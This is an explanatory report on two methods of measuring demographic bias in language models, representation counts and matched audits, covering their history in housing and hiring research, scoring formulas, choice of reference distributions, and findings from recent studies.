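# Representation counts and matched audits as measures of bias in language models

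## Two ways to measure bias and what each one asks

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, and people now use such models for conversation, fiction, customer service and sorting job applications. "Demographic bias" loosely refers to differences in a model's output by gender, race, age or other group traits.

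Researchers commonly measure bias in language models in one of two ways. A representation count records how often each group appears in text the model writes and compares the shares with a standard the researcher chooses, called the reference distribution, which may be equal shares, census figures, or labour statistics. A matched audit gives the model inputs that are identical except for one sign of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the responses. Social scientists used matched audits to study landlords and employers long before researchers applied them to software. They call the method a paired test or, when it uses letters and résumés, a correspondence experiment.

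A publisher might use a language model to write short stories about engineers, while an engineering firm uses the same model to decide which applicants to interview. If the engineer is a man in 90 of 100 stories, that count measures who appears in the stories. The publisher may have good reason to care about the count, but the firm learns almost nothing from it about whether the model treats a woman who applies worse than a man with the same record. To find out, the firm can put "Emily" on one copy of a résumé and "Greg" on another, and have the model judge each copy separately. The résumé is the base profile, the name is the cue, and the comparison tests whether the cue changes the response.

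The model could pass either test and fail the other. It might write men into nine stories out of ten and still reach the same decision on Emily and Greg every time, because a finished résumé already supplies the details that the model would otherwise fill in with its idea of an engineer. Or its developer might have trained it to alternate men and women in fiction, which makes the count even, and it might still score résumés slightly lower when they carry a woman's name. Both cases are hypothetical but logically possible.

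"Passing" a count also depends on a choice. If one engineer in six in a country's labour statistics is a woman, a model that puts ten women in a hundred stories falls somewhat short of the statistics and very far short of equal shares. A matched audit needs no outside standard of that sort, because each version of the résumé serves as the standard for the other. (It does need a judgement that the cue ought to be irrelevant. In medicine, a patient's sex can rightly change the advice.)

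### The harm each measure was built to find

Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly denies people in some group a resource or an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or a flat. Representational harm occurs because of how a system portrays a group, or because it leaves the group out. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the distinction to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Its example of representational harm is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. The search doesn't deny anyone a job, but seeing many results like these may affect what people believe.

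Representation counts belong to this second concern. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced the benchmark *HELM*, which counts words that signify a group across a model's output to detect what the paper calls erasure and over-representation. *HELM* also includes tests that swap the group term in an input, but the paper classes these as "fairness" rather than "bias" because they measure whether the model still gets a task right.

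A count needs many outputs because it measures a harm that no single output can show. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "he was a doctor". The sentence is harmless by itself, but a model does harm if it nearly always makes its doctors male when the context leaves their gender open.

The matched audit comes from the study of jobs and housing, so it has been about allocation, or who gets what, from the start. Researchers in language technology were slow to study allocation. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of work on bias in language processing, found thirty papers that gave allocational harm as a motive and only four that measured it or tried to reduce it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, point out that even those four studied the classification of people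 by occupation rather than real hiring decisions. Rauh and colleagues reviewed the main benchmarks of 2022 and found none that directly measured allocation.

One reason is that there was less to measure. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* observed in 2023 that language systems do not typically hand out opportunities. That observation soon became outdated. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software, must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

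Rauh and colleagues also write that representational harms are often upstream of allocational ones. If so, a lopsided count might be an early warning. But their claim is about how stereotypes work in a society, over years and through many people. It does not establish that a particular model that writes lopsided stories will also make lopsided decisions, which has to be tested on models.

### Counts are not association tests

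Association tests are another kind of measurement, often grouped with counts. They measure which traits or statuses a model links to a group, either by asking the model directly or by using the probabilities it gives to words. OpenAI ran one on GPT-3, giving it prompts of the form "The [occupation] was a" and comparing the probabilities of male and female continuations. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) puts this test under "demographic representation", alongside counts of words in generated text. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) defines demographic representation as how often groups come up in what a model writes, but illustrates it with the probabilities of a male and a female word after "The doctor was a".

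The same association can produce very different counts. Suppose a model writing about a doctor gives the male word a probability of 60 percent and the female word 40 percent. If the user has set it to always write the likelier word, every doctor will be a man. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 60 in 100 doctors will be men.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* distinguishes the two measures with an example of four short outputs, three about a mathematician and one about a family playing soccer. The four outputs contain five male words and two female ones, which is a count of representation. The sentences about the mathematician contain three male words and one female word, which shows the gender the model associates with mathematics. A developer could even out the first pair of numbers by having the model write more about mothers and daughters, but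 the second pair would not change.

When a prompt names an occupation, such as engineer, the share of women in the resulting stories shows who appears in them and also something about how the model connects gender with that occupation. This report still treats the share as a representation count because the researcher reads finished text of the kind a user would get, rather than probing the model's word probabilities or stated opinions.

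### From paired testers to fictitious résumés

Both the term "audit" and the method came to software from social science. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) note that people now use the term loosely for many ways of examining an algorithm, though it remains closely tied to the older experiments on discrimination.

In *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, Oh and Yinger (2015) report that the first published reference to a housing audit they could find concerns Manhattan in 1953 and 1954. A local civil rights committee sent a Black person or couple to a broker's office to ask about apartments of a certain type, then sent a white tester with the same request. It found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms it visited. In Los Angeles in 1955, a white couple and then a Black house-hunter visited twelve brokers selling in a new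 district of 12,000 homes, and all twelve discriminated. Campaigners adopted the method, including the Chicago movement that Martin Luther King joined in 1966, and the federal government eventually did too. The government's first national study, in 1977, included 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, according to Turner and James (2015) in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*.

A raw tally of tests in which the white tester did better can overstate discrimination, because two visits to the same office may differ for reasons unrelated to race, such as someone else renting the flat between visits or the agent wanting to go home. Many researchers therefore subtract the share of tests that favoured the minority tester from the share that favoured the white tester. In two cities, the national study of 2000 also included a third visit, by a tester of the same race as one of the first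 two. Any difference in treatment between the two same-race testers had to be noise. Turner and James conclude from this small trial that most, and perhaps all, of the cases favouring minority testers were random. Researchers can use the same method in other matched audits by running the same version twice and seeing how often the response changes.

Sending people to test for discrimination raised more serious problems than chance, which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*. Researchers matched testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairdo, but critics replied that many differences must remain. The testers also knew the purpose of the study and might unintentionally produce the expected result. Because testers were expensive, studies used few pairs, and one badly matched pair could swing the findings. The underlying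 problem is that researchers cannot randomly assign a person's race, though they can randomly assign the name on a letter. Oh and Yinger trace the first study using this method to Jowell and Prescott-Clarke, who tested British employers in 1970.

Later work most often copies Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper ads for jobs in sales, administration, clerical support and customer service in Boston and Chicago. They adapted the résumés from real ones on job sites and sorted them into stronger and weaker before assigning names. For most ads, they sent two résumés of each quality, randomly giving one stronger and one weaker résumé African American-sounding names and the other two White-sounding names. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public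 places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records but did not strike many people that way.

Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African American names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Because callbacks were rare, that gap meant about 50 percent more callbacks for White names, roughly the same advantage as eight additional years of experience. Employers treated the two groups alike in about 88 percent of ads, chiefly because 83 percent of employers called nobody. They favoured White applicants in 8.4 percent of ads and African American applicants in 3.5 percent, so the gap comes from only about 12 percent of ads.

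The authors acknowledge the study's limits. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, and newspaper ads are only one way to find work. Names are also an imperfect proxy for race, because some employers may not have noticed the name and names can also signal social class.

Each employer saw similar résumés with names assigned at random. Sending an employer the same résumé under two names would have revealed the experiment. A researcher can make a closer comparison with a language model by submitting exactly the same résumé under each name in separate sessions, because the model need not have any record of the first session during the second.

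Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a far larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs. They returned repeatedly to the same 108 large companies rather than taking ads as they came, and applied to up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. A job normally received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one member of each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the Black contact rate. Later papers sometimes give a different figure for this study (Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 points), but 2.1 is the original article's headline result.

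That is fairly close to the 2004 result in percentage points but much smaller in proportion, partly because these employers contacted many more applicants overall.

The averages also hide differences between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. The average gender gap was close to zero, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have reported equal treatment.

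### Why random assignment supports a causal claim

Researchers cannot tell from ordinary employment data whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. If Black workers in a survey earn less than white workers with the same schooling, the reason may be discrimination or something in the application that the survey did not record.

Random assignment avoids this problem without anyone having to list what the survey left out. If a coin toss decides whether each résumé in a stack gets the name Emily or Lakisha, good résumés, awkward gaps and smart addresses will be split about equally between the two names, and more nearly so as the stack grows. If employers then treat the two groups more differently than chance would explain, the name is the only systematic difference that could account for it. When both versions share one base profile,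 as in an audit of a model, there is even less to balance. Randomness in the model's output and the question of which names should stand for a group still remain. The resulting claim is about the effect of the cue. Bertrand and Mullainathan note in a footnote that their "racial differences" are, strictly, effects of how a name sounds.

A count involves no random assignment. Kline and colleagues contrast their experiment with an older kind of evidence in American discrimination law, the "inexorable zero", which is the complete absence of some group from a company's workforce. In an example from federal guidance, Black people make up 20 percent of the applicants for a company's manufacturing jobs and get none of the 87 jobs it fills in six years. A company that hired at random from those applicants would hire no Black people less than once in a hundred million tries. A count can therefore be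 strong evidence of discrimination, but only when compared with the applicant pool, and it is often hard to establish who applied and whether they were qualified.

There is no applicant pool to compare with the ninety men in a hundred stories. The imbalance may come from the books and web pages the model learned from, the developer's later training, the wording of the prompt or the conventions of the genre, and the count can't separate these causes. To find out whether the wording matters, a researcher has to vary it at random, keep everything else fixed, and count again under each version. The count is then the outcome of an experiment, and the random change to the prompt supports the causal claim.

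## How to count who appears in generated text

In a representation count, the researcher writes prompts that don't specify the characters' group, has the model answer each prompt many times, assigns each character to a group, calculates each group's share and compares the shares with a reference distribution. Choices at every step can change the result, and the choice of reference can reverse it.

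### Prompts and repetition

The prompt has to name a role without hinting at who fills it. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. They also asked for the character's full name so they could infer gender from it. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had models fill in a profile of a worker in the United States, with fields for gender and ethnicity. A form leaves the researcher little to infer, but it makes the model state details it might have left out of a story.

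In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of prompt on six models that were current in the summer of 2026. When the prompt didn't ask for demographic details, only gender had enough usable labels to compare all six models. The researchers could compare race, religion and sexual orientation only when the prompt told the model to state them. That instruction can change which characters the model invents, so they don't pool the two sets of stories.

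A count describes a model together with a prompt, and the language of the prompt matters too. In a preliminary run on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zheng and colleagues found that women made up 68 percent of the characters with English prompts and 43 percent with matching Chinese prompts.

The researcher repeats each prompt in a fresh session so that no story can influence the next. Chen and colleagues did this 75 times per occupation for each model. Zheng and colleagues did it 30 times per combination of role, country and format, which leaves a wide margin of error around any single share. Studies often keep the default settings because most users do. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words, and found that changing it made little difference to the mix of genders in their stories.

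### Assigning characters to groups

The simplest way to assign gender or race is to search the text for words on a list. The *HELM* benchmark, introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, lists twenty female words, such as "she", "mother" and "nieces", and twenty male ones. For race it lists twenty White, twenty Asian and sixteen Hispanic surnames.

Counting with a word list misses anyone the list has no word for. *HELM* has no list for Black people. A story full of Black characters may add nothing to the count, or it may add to the White total, because Williams, Jackson and Johnson are on the White list and many Black Americans have those names. A character with only a first name usually isn't counted under any race, unless the name is Scott or Martin, which are also on the White list. The gender lists lack "wife" and "husband". Gaps like these leave many outputs with no listed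 word, which readers can't tell from the final shares alone. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package that computes both of *HELM*'s measures, lets users supply their own lists. They can fix particular omissions this way, but they still have to think of the missing words.

In English, pronouns are a good indicator of a character's gender if the researcher knows whom they refer to. If a bear and a farmer enter a store and "she" buys honey, a word count doesn't show which of them is female. Finkley and colleagues used a program that links each pronoun to a character, then compared its output with 200 stories they had labelled by hand. The program scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no missed labels and no false ones.

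Chen and colleagues avoided using pronouns to identify the main character's gender because some of their stories had several characters and others were in the first person. Instead, they used a classifier that estimates how likely a name is to belong to a man or a woman, and dropped names for which the two were almost equally likely. The classifier was right 98.77 percent of the time on 3,000 stories that they labelled by hand. It could still often be wrong about a small set of names, such as those from one language, so a researcher should check the errors separately for each group of names.

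Race is harder to infer from a name than gender, because people of different races share many names. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) handles this with fractional counting. If 60 percent of the people with some name are White and 40 percent are Black, a character with that name adds 0.6 to the White total and 0.4 to the Black total. The totals then reflect the uncertainty, though the method can't determine the race of any one character.

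The remaining option is to read the stories. Zheng and colleagues had a language model read and label them, with instructions to accept only explicit statements and never to guess from a name, a job or a dish. In a small check by a human reader, about 90 percent of the model's labels were right, and it had found about 94 percent of the labels it should have found. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, a study of caste and religion, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) coded 7,200 stories by hand. They assigned no religion to about 8 percent of the stories they coded for religion. In stories set in the state of Odisha, 18.2 percent of caste names matched nothing in government records or on the web, so those castes do not seem to exist. An automatic classifier might well have assigned those names to real castes.

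### Characters with no stated gender

A group's share of characters depends on whether the total includes characters who belong to no group, and the right choice is not obvious. Finkley and colleagues faced this problem when they gave six models a line in which a bear, a mouse or another talking animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store, and asked for up to three more sentences. In 57.2 percent of the 23,800 stories, the animal had no gender, because the model called it "it" or just repeated a phrase like "the bear". The animal was male in 40.6 percent and female in 2.2 percent.

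The male share is well under half if neutral animals are counted in the denominator and about 95 percent if they aren't. The choice also changes which model looks best. Female animals appeared in 3.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories, the highest share of any model, and in 3.2 percent of OLMo 3's. But OLMo 3 rarely gave an animal any gender, and 22 percent of its gendered animals were female, compared with 10 percent of Claude's. The remedy is to publish both figures along with the share of outputs that have no label.

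Finkley and colleagues call their finding "neutrality bites", meaning that a model can avoid the appearance of bias by avoiding gender while female characters all but vanish. They grant that neutral language is often a good thing, and nobody is wronged when a pig is "it". A comparison with human writers helps to separate the two. About 1,300 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, had completed nearly the same line about the river. They left the animal neutral in 46.7 percent of stories, against 65.6 percent for the models in that setting. Among the animals that did have a gender, 25 percent were female in the human stories and 8 percent in the models'. Neutral wording accounts for some of the missing female animals, then, but the models also choose "she" much less often when they choose at all. (The readers were volunteers, so they may not write like people in general.)

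### The two HELM scores

*HELM* turns its word counts into two scores. For the one it calls demographic representation, the researcher adds up how often the words on group *i*'s list occur in all the model's outputs. Call that total C(i). With *k* groups, the group's observed share is

P(i) = C(i) / [C(1) + C(2) + … + C(k)]

The score is the total variation distance between the observed shares and the reference shares R(i), which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

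score = ½ × [ |P(1) − R(1)| + … + |P(k) − R(k)| ]

*HELM* uses equal shares as its reference, so R(i) is 1/k for each of the k groups. A score of 0 means all groups come up equally often. The worst possible score is (k − 1)/k, when one group gets every mention. This is 0.5 for two genders and 2/3 for three racial groups.

The other score measures stereotypical associations. The researcher picks a term such as "mathematician", counts group words only in outputs that contain it, and again computes the distance from equal shares. *HELM* repeats this for a long list of professions or adjectives and averages the results.

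The four short outputs described earlier contain five male words and two female ones, so the shares are 5/7 (0.714) and 2/7 (0.286). Each share differs from 0.5 by 0.214. The demographic representation score is half the sum of these two differences, which is also 0.214. The three outputs about the mathematician contain three male words and one female word, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score for that term is 0.25.

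These formulas count words, so they can miss an imbalance among the characters. Suppose nine stories each have a male main character and two male words, while a tenth has a female main character and eighteen female words. The totals are 18 and 18, so the score is 0, indicating balance, even though nine of the ten main characters are men. Chen et al. and van der Linden et al. avoid this by counting one main character per output.

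An even total can also hide stereotyped roles. If a model writes 100 stories about engineers, all men, and 100 about nurses, all women, and uses gendered words at the same rate in each, its demographic representation score is 0. Splitting the count by occupation reveals the problem, because the association score for each job is 0.5, the maximum. But that score doesn't show which gender is overrepresented in each job, so a model that made every engineer a woman and every nurse a man would also get 0.5.

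### How the reference decides the verdict

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about lawyers, 70 of the lawyers are women, and women make up 40 percent of the profession according to labour statistics. To measure the public's stereotype of the job, Chen and colleagues use an older survey in which people rated occupations from 1 (entirely female) to 7 (entirely male). They turn a rating into a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. A rating of 4.9 for lawyers would mean 65 percent male and 35 percent female.

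The table compares the invented result with each reference. The last column gives the representation ratio from *Laissez-Faire Harms*, which is the generated share divided by the reference share. Unlike the distance, this ratio shows whether a group is over- or underrepresented relative to the reference.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Distance | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.20 | 1.40 |
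| Labour statistics | 40% | 0.30 | 1.75 |
| Stereotype ratings | 35% | 0.35 | 2.00 |

All three distances come from an excess of women, but they call for different responses. If the stories ought to resemble the profession, 0.30 is a large error. The 0.35 distance from the stereotype could be good news, since hardly anyone wants stories to match it. If the developer reduced the share of women to 45 percent, the model would have too few women by the standard of equal shares and too many by the labour statistics, with a distance of 0.05 in both cases.

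*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ideal references, which people set as a goal, from empirical ones, which come from data about the world. It adds that a model may match real-world data and still be undesirable, since those data may reflect injustice.

Equal shares are the usual ideal. They need no data, they don't carry past exclusion into the standard, and they make small groups as visible as large ones. But they depend on how the categories are defined. The American census figures that Zheng and colleagues use have eight racial and ethnic groups, from 57.8 percent for White people who are not Hispanic to 0.2 percent for Pacific Islanders. A model that reproduced those figures exactly would be at a distance of 0.52 from equal shares. Splitting one of the eight groups into two would raise its members' combined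 ideal share from one eighth to two ninths, even if the population stayed the same. With two genders this hardly matters, because equal shares nearly match the population.

Zheng and colleagues defend using the makeup of the national population as the target. No single story about an invented doctor is an error, because the doctor is not a sample from the real profession. Over many stories, however, a model distributes chances to be pictured in the role. Because the prompt names a country, they take its residents as the people with a claim to those chances. Each resident counts equally unless someone gives a reason to weight some more than others, so each group's target is its share of the population. They state these premises openly and accept that the intended audience or a language community might be the relevant public for other uses. Their approach sets the same target for nurses as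 for chief executives, which many people will find odd.

The case for labour statistics is strongest when the user wants a realistic workforce. Someone who simulates an industry, or sets a story in a particular period, has reason to complain if the cast over- or under-represents a group. But Zheng and colleagues argue that the figures result partly from schooling, barriers to entry and discrimination, and that measuring them accurately doesn't show that fiction should copy them. Van der Linden and colleagues use labour statistics throughout, but as a description rather than a goal. The American table they use also leaves people out, as it has no non-binary category and no combined categories such as Black women.

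Stereotype ratings make sense as a reference distribution only for diagnosis. They help a researcher find out where a model's pattern might come from, but matching them exactly would not be a good result. No reference distribution can show what readers come to believe after many such stories.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters by scoring the same stories against equal shares instead of population shares. They scored race, religion and sexual orientation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another distance that runs from 0 to 1. The models' overall scores fell slightly, from 0.51–0.61 to 0.46–0.56. But the scores for individual combinations of trait, role and country moved by about 0.3 on average, some up and some down. A change of reference can therefore alter many individual results even when the overall average changes little.

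### From male defaults to female ones

The best-known early figure comes from OpenAI's association test on GPT-3, which found that 83 percent of 388 occupations leaned male, according to *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models*. Later models lean female, at least in stories about jobs.

Chen and colleagues collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations from each of ten models, mostly from 2024 and including GPT-4o. Women made up at least 80 percent of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. The median occupation on the list is 47.3 percent male in American labour statistics, but it was less than 20 percent male in every model's stories. The shift toward women also appeared in jobs such as lawyer, which the public rates as neutral or slightly male.

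They then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared the order with both references. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.46 and 0.74 for the stereotype ratings and between 0.34 and 0.66 for the labour statistics. All ten models matched the stereotypes more closely, but sometimes by a small margin (0.57 against 0.54 for GPT-4o). The significance tests checked whether each figure differed from zero, not whether the two differed from each other. It is more certain that the models kept a conventional ordering of jobs while raising the share of women in almost all of them.

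The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, still lean towards women in at least one prominent case. When asked 30 times for a chief executive in the United States, the six models chose a woman 77 to 100 percent of the time. Women make up 33.0 percent of real chief executives and 49.8 percent of the population, so the models overrepresent them by either reference.

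Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training, the training on example answers and human ratings that follows a model's training on raw text. Their evidence is that GPT-2 XL, which predates the heavy use of post-training, wrote men into 82 percent of its stories. This is suggestive at best, because GPT-2 XL is also far smaller and learned from different text. Comparing who appears in one model's stories before and after post-training would be a much better test.

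Finkley and colleagues chose animals for their stories partly because they guessed that developers would not have thought to adjust for them. GPT-4o, which is in both studies, wrote mostly women into the job stories but about fourteen male animals for every female one. This is another hint that post-training may have raised the number of women in stories about occupations and left the model's other outputs unchanged, although the prompts differ in many other ways too. An auditor who suspects this kind of correction can check whether the totals have shifted while the ranking of jobs has stayed the same, and whether the majority gender reverses when the prompt moves to a subject that developers are unlikely to have considered.

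### One kind of person per job

Van der Linden and colleagues generated more than 1.5 million worker profiles across 41 occupations with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Gender varied little within each occupation. With either DeepSeek or Mistral, all the profiles for a typical occupation had the same gender. GPT-4 was nearly as uniform, and Gemini gave the more common gender 89 percent of the time.

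In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the gender the model favored was the minority in the real workforce. In 20 of those 27, the model made women the majority in a job held mostly by men. All four models made most chefs women, although women are 23 percent of American chefs.

Whether these models overrepresent women overall depends on the summary method. The average share of women across occupations is slightly higher than in the labour statistics. In a regression that pools the four models, the share of women at the median occupation is 6.1 points too low, but in separate regressions for three of the four models it is 7 to 11 points too high. The slope, which shows whether a model exaggerates existing differences between jobs, is more consistent across the regressions. For gender, it is somewhat too steep in three models and about right in Gemini.

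The average White share was 31 percentage points below the labour statistics and the Black share 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 above. Gemini made 99.9 percent of housekeepers Hispanic. Part of the White shortfall probably comes from mismatched categories. In the American labour statistics a worker can count as both White and Hispanic, so the groups add up to more than 100 percent, whereas the models gave almost every persona a single label. The four gaps sum to −11 points, but they would sum to zero if the statistics and the models used the same exclusive categories. The Black shortfall is harder to attribute to this mismatch. Black personas were nearly absent from most occupations and appeared mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver.

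Seth and colleagues found a similar narrowing in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about India. They asked the 2023 model for stories about births, weddings and deaths in four states, and compared the results with the 2011 census. Half the prompts asked the model to mention caste where relevant. "General" castes are those outside the government's lists of disadvantaged groups. In the birth stories, their share was 34 percentage points above the census figure in Odisha and 54 points above it in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

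The researchers then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This had uneven effects on caste. General castes fell below their real share in some states but remained heavily overrepresented in Uttar Pradesh. The mix of religions changed little except in Odisha, where stories about unnamed "tribal" customs replaced some of the Hindu ones.

Seth and colleagues conclude that the model has a winner-take-all tendency. Muslims are 14 percent of Indians and there is plenty of text about them, so a lack of material seems unlikely to explain their near-absence. Their conclusion remains a conjecture because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model was trained on, but it fits the uniform profiles that van der Linden and colleagues found in models from four companies.

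Marriages between castes were far more common in the wedding stories than in real life, where most families still marry within their caste. A count of groups would miss this even if every total were right. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model picks each partner's caste independently. If three groups make up 30, 50 and 20 percent of a population and couples form at random, 62 percent of marriages will be between groups. The rates in the stories were roughly what this calculation predicts for each state.

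## How to build a matched audit of a model's decisions

A matched audit takes more preparation than a representation count, which needs only a prompt and a lot of output. The researcher collects base profiles, writes versions of each that differ only in a cue suggesting a group, removes details that conflict with the cue, and checks that the model can tell which group each version suggests. The researcher then sends each version to the model in a separate request, using the same settings, and compares the answers across versions of the same profile. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) carried out these steps on real job applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

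### Choosing the base profiles

Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included a résumé and video answers to interview questions, and transcribed the videos. Real applications have the untidy detail that a working system would have to process, but they are hard to get and full of clues about who the applicant is.

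Invented profiles are easier to control. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and invented applicants, giving each a school, grades and earlier jobs suited to the area and industry. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wanted to cover a wide range of decisions, so they had a language model suggest ones that people might one day hand to language models, from approving a mortgage to judging a figure skating contest. The model wrote a short case for each, phrased so that "yes" was the good outcome for the person described. The researchers read all 96 cases and kept 70.

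Some of the profiles should be close calls, because an audit that uses only very strong and very weak applicants can miss differences in how a model treats groups. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application, without specifying the outcome. In every group, Mistral 7B accepted between 98 and 99 percent of applicants described as highly qualified and fewer than 1 percent of those described as not qualified. Among applicants described as "somewhat qualified," it accepted 52.8 percent of those with White men's names and 42.9 percent of those with White women's names.

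A pilot can reveal other reasons why a model's answer doesn't change. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) first gave four models medical cases that included the patient's own pain rating, and asked the models to assess the pain. Two models copied the patient's rating every time, and the other two usually did. The patient's race could hardly affect a copied rating, so the researchers removed the rating from the cases and started again.

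### Writing the versions

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders. They changed the applicant's name wherever it appeared, along with titles such as "Ms." and third-person pronouns. They used twenty pairs of first and last names for each group, and picked the most typical names with a statistical model trained on North Carolina voter records.

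Using many names matters because a single name can have its own effect, and names can also signal other things, such as social class. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Young and Matthews used two White men's names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. The average difference between the other groups and the second name, Todd Walsh, was 0.01 points on a ten-point scale.

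The rest of the file must not contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues removed mentions of a husband or wife, being a mother or father, and the applicant's ethnic background. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's college or a historically Black one would reveal the applicant's gender or race. The random choice adds some noise but doesn't favour any group on average.

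Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, had to search more widely for words to change because their applications to a master's programme included essays and letters of recommendation. They used language models to change words like "son" and "daughter", job titles like "waitress", and mentions of fraternity and sorority memberships. Many applicants wrote about their home country, so the researchers gave each one the name of a past applicant from the same country.

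The more details an auditor changes between versions, the more the result reflects how the model treats a person who comes across as a woman or a man, rather than how it treats a name. Both are reasonable to measure, but the results can differ. Tamkin and colleagues wrote one set of versions that stated race and gender outright and another that only implied them through names, and the effects of race were much smaller with names.

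Before interpreting any result, the auditor should check that the model can identify the applicant's group from the cue. Gaebler and colleagues showed the models the altered applications and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. The failures came mainly from weaker models that refused to answer or wrote nonsense, and when those models did name a group, it was usually the right one. Without this check, an auditor who finds no gap can't tell whether race had no effect on the model's decisions or the model failed to detect it.

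### Requests, settings and unusable answers

Each version goes in its own request because a model that sees two files identical except for the name could easily work out that it is being tested. (Asking a model to choose between two applicants is also a different task from asking it to rate one, and can give a different result.)

The researcher also has to decide what to record. Gao and colleagues asked for a single word, "yes" or "no". Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary of the applicant followed by ratings from 1 to 5, and analysed the overall hiring rating. Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to "yes", which is the most sensitive of these measures. If a name lowers that probability from 70 to 65 percent, "yes" is still the likelier answer, and a record of yes-or-no answers may not show the change. But an applicant gains or loses only when the decision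 changes.

A model's settings affect how much its answers vary by chance. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely word. Gaebler and colleagues kept the default settings, under which a model's ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point. When answers vary like this, the auditor needs to know how often they change when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews measured this by repeating identical prompts. When the prompts stated the patient's race and sex, Ministral 3 changed its answer on whether to recommend a strong opioid in 17.1 percent of repeats. When they also changed the patient's race or sex, the figure was 18.8 percent, nearly all of which repetition alone would produce.

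The auditor should also publish the exact model version and whether its reasoning mode was on. In the pain study, turning reasoning on made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often to every group of patients.

Some answers will be unusable, and an auditor needs to check whether these are more common for some groups than for others. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the teaching study, covers eleven models. Ten of them gave a usable rating at least 98 percent of the time, but Mixtral 8x7B failed in about a quarter of cases, and its failure rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian applicants than for White ones. If an auditor drops such failures, the remaining applications may no longer be comparable.

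### The audit gap

Isley and colleagues define the audit gap formally. Let X be a base profile drawn at random from some pool, let T(X, m) and T(X, f) be its male and female versions, and let h be the model's output, such as a rating. Then

gap = E[ h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f)) ]

The E stands for the expected value, the average over all profiles in the pool and over any random choices in writing the versions, such as which name to use. If the model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, the average should cover those tries too. To estimate the gap, the researcher subtracts the female version's output from the male version's within each profile and averages the differences. With this order of subtraction, a positive gap favours men.

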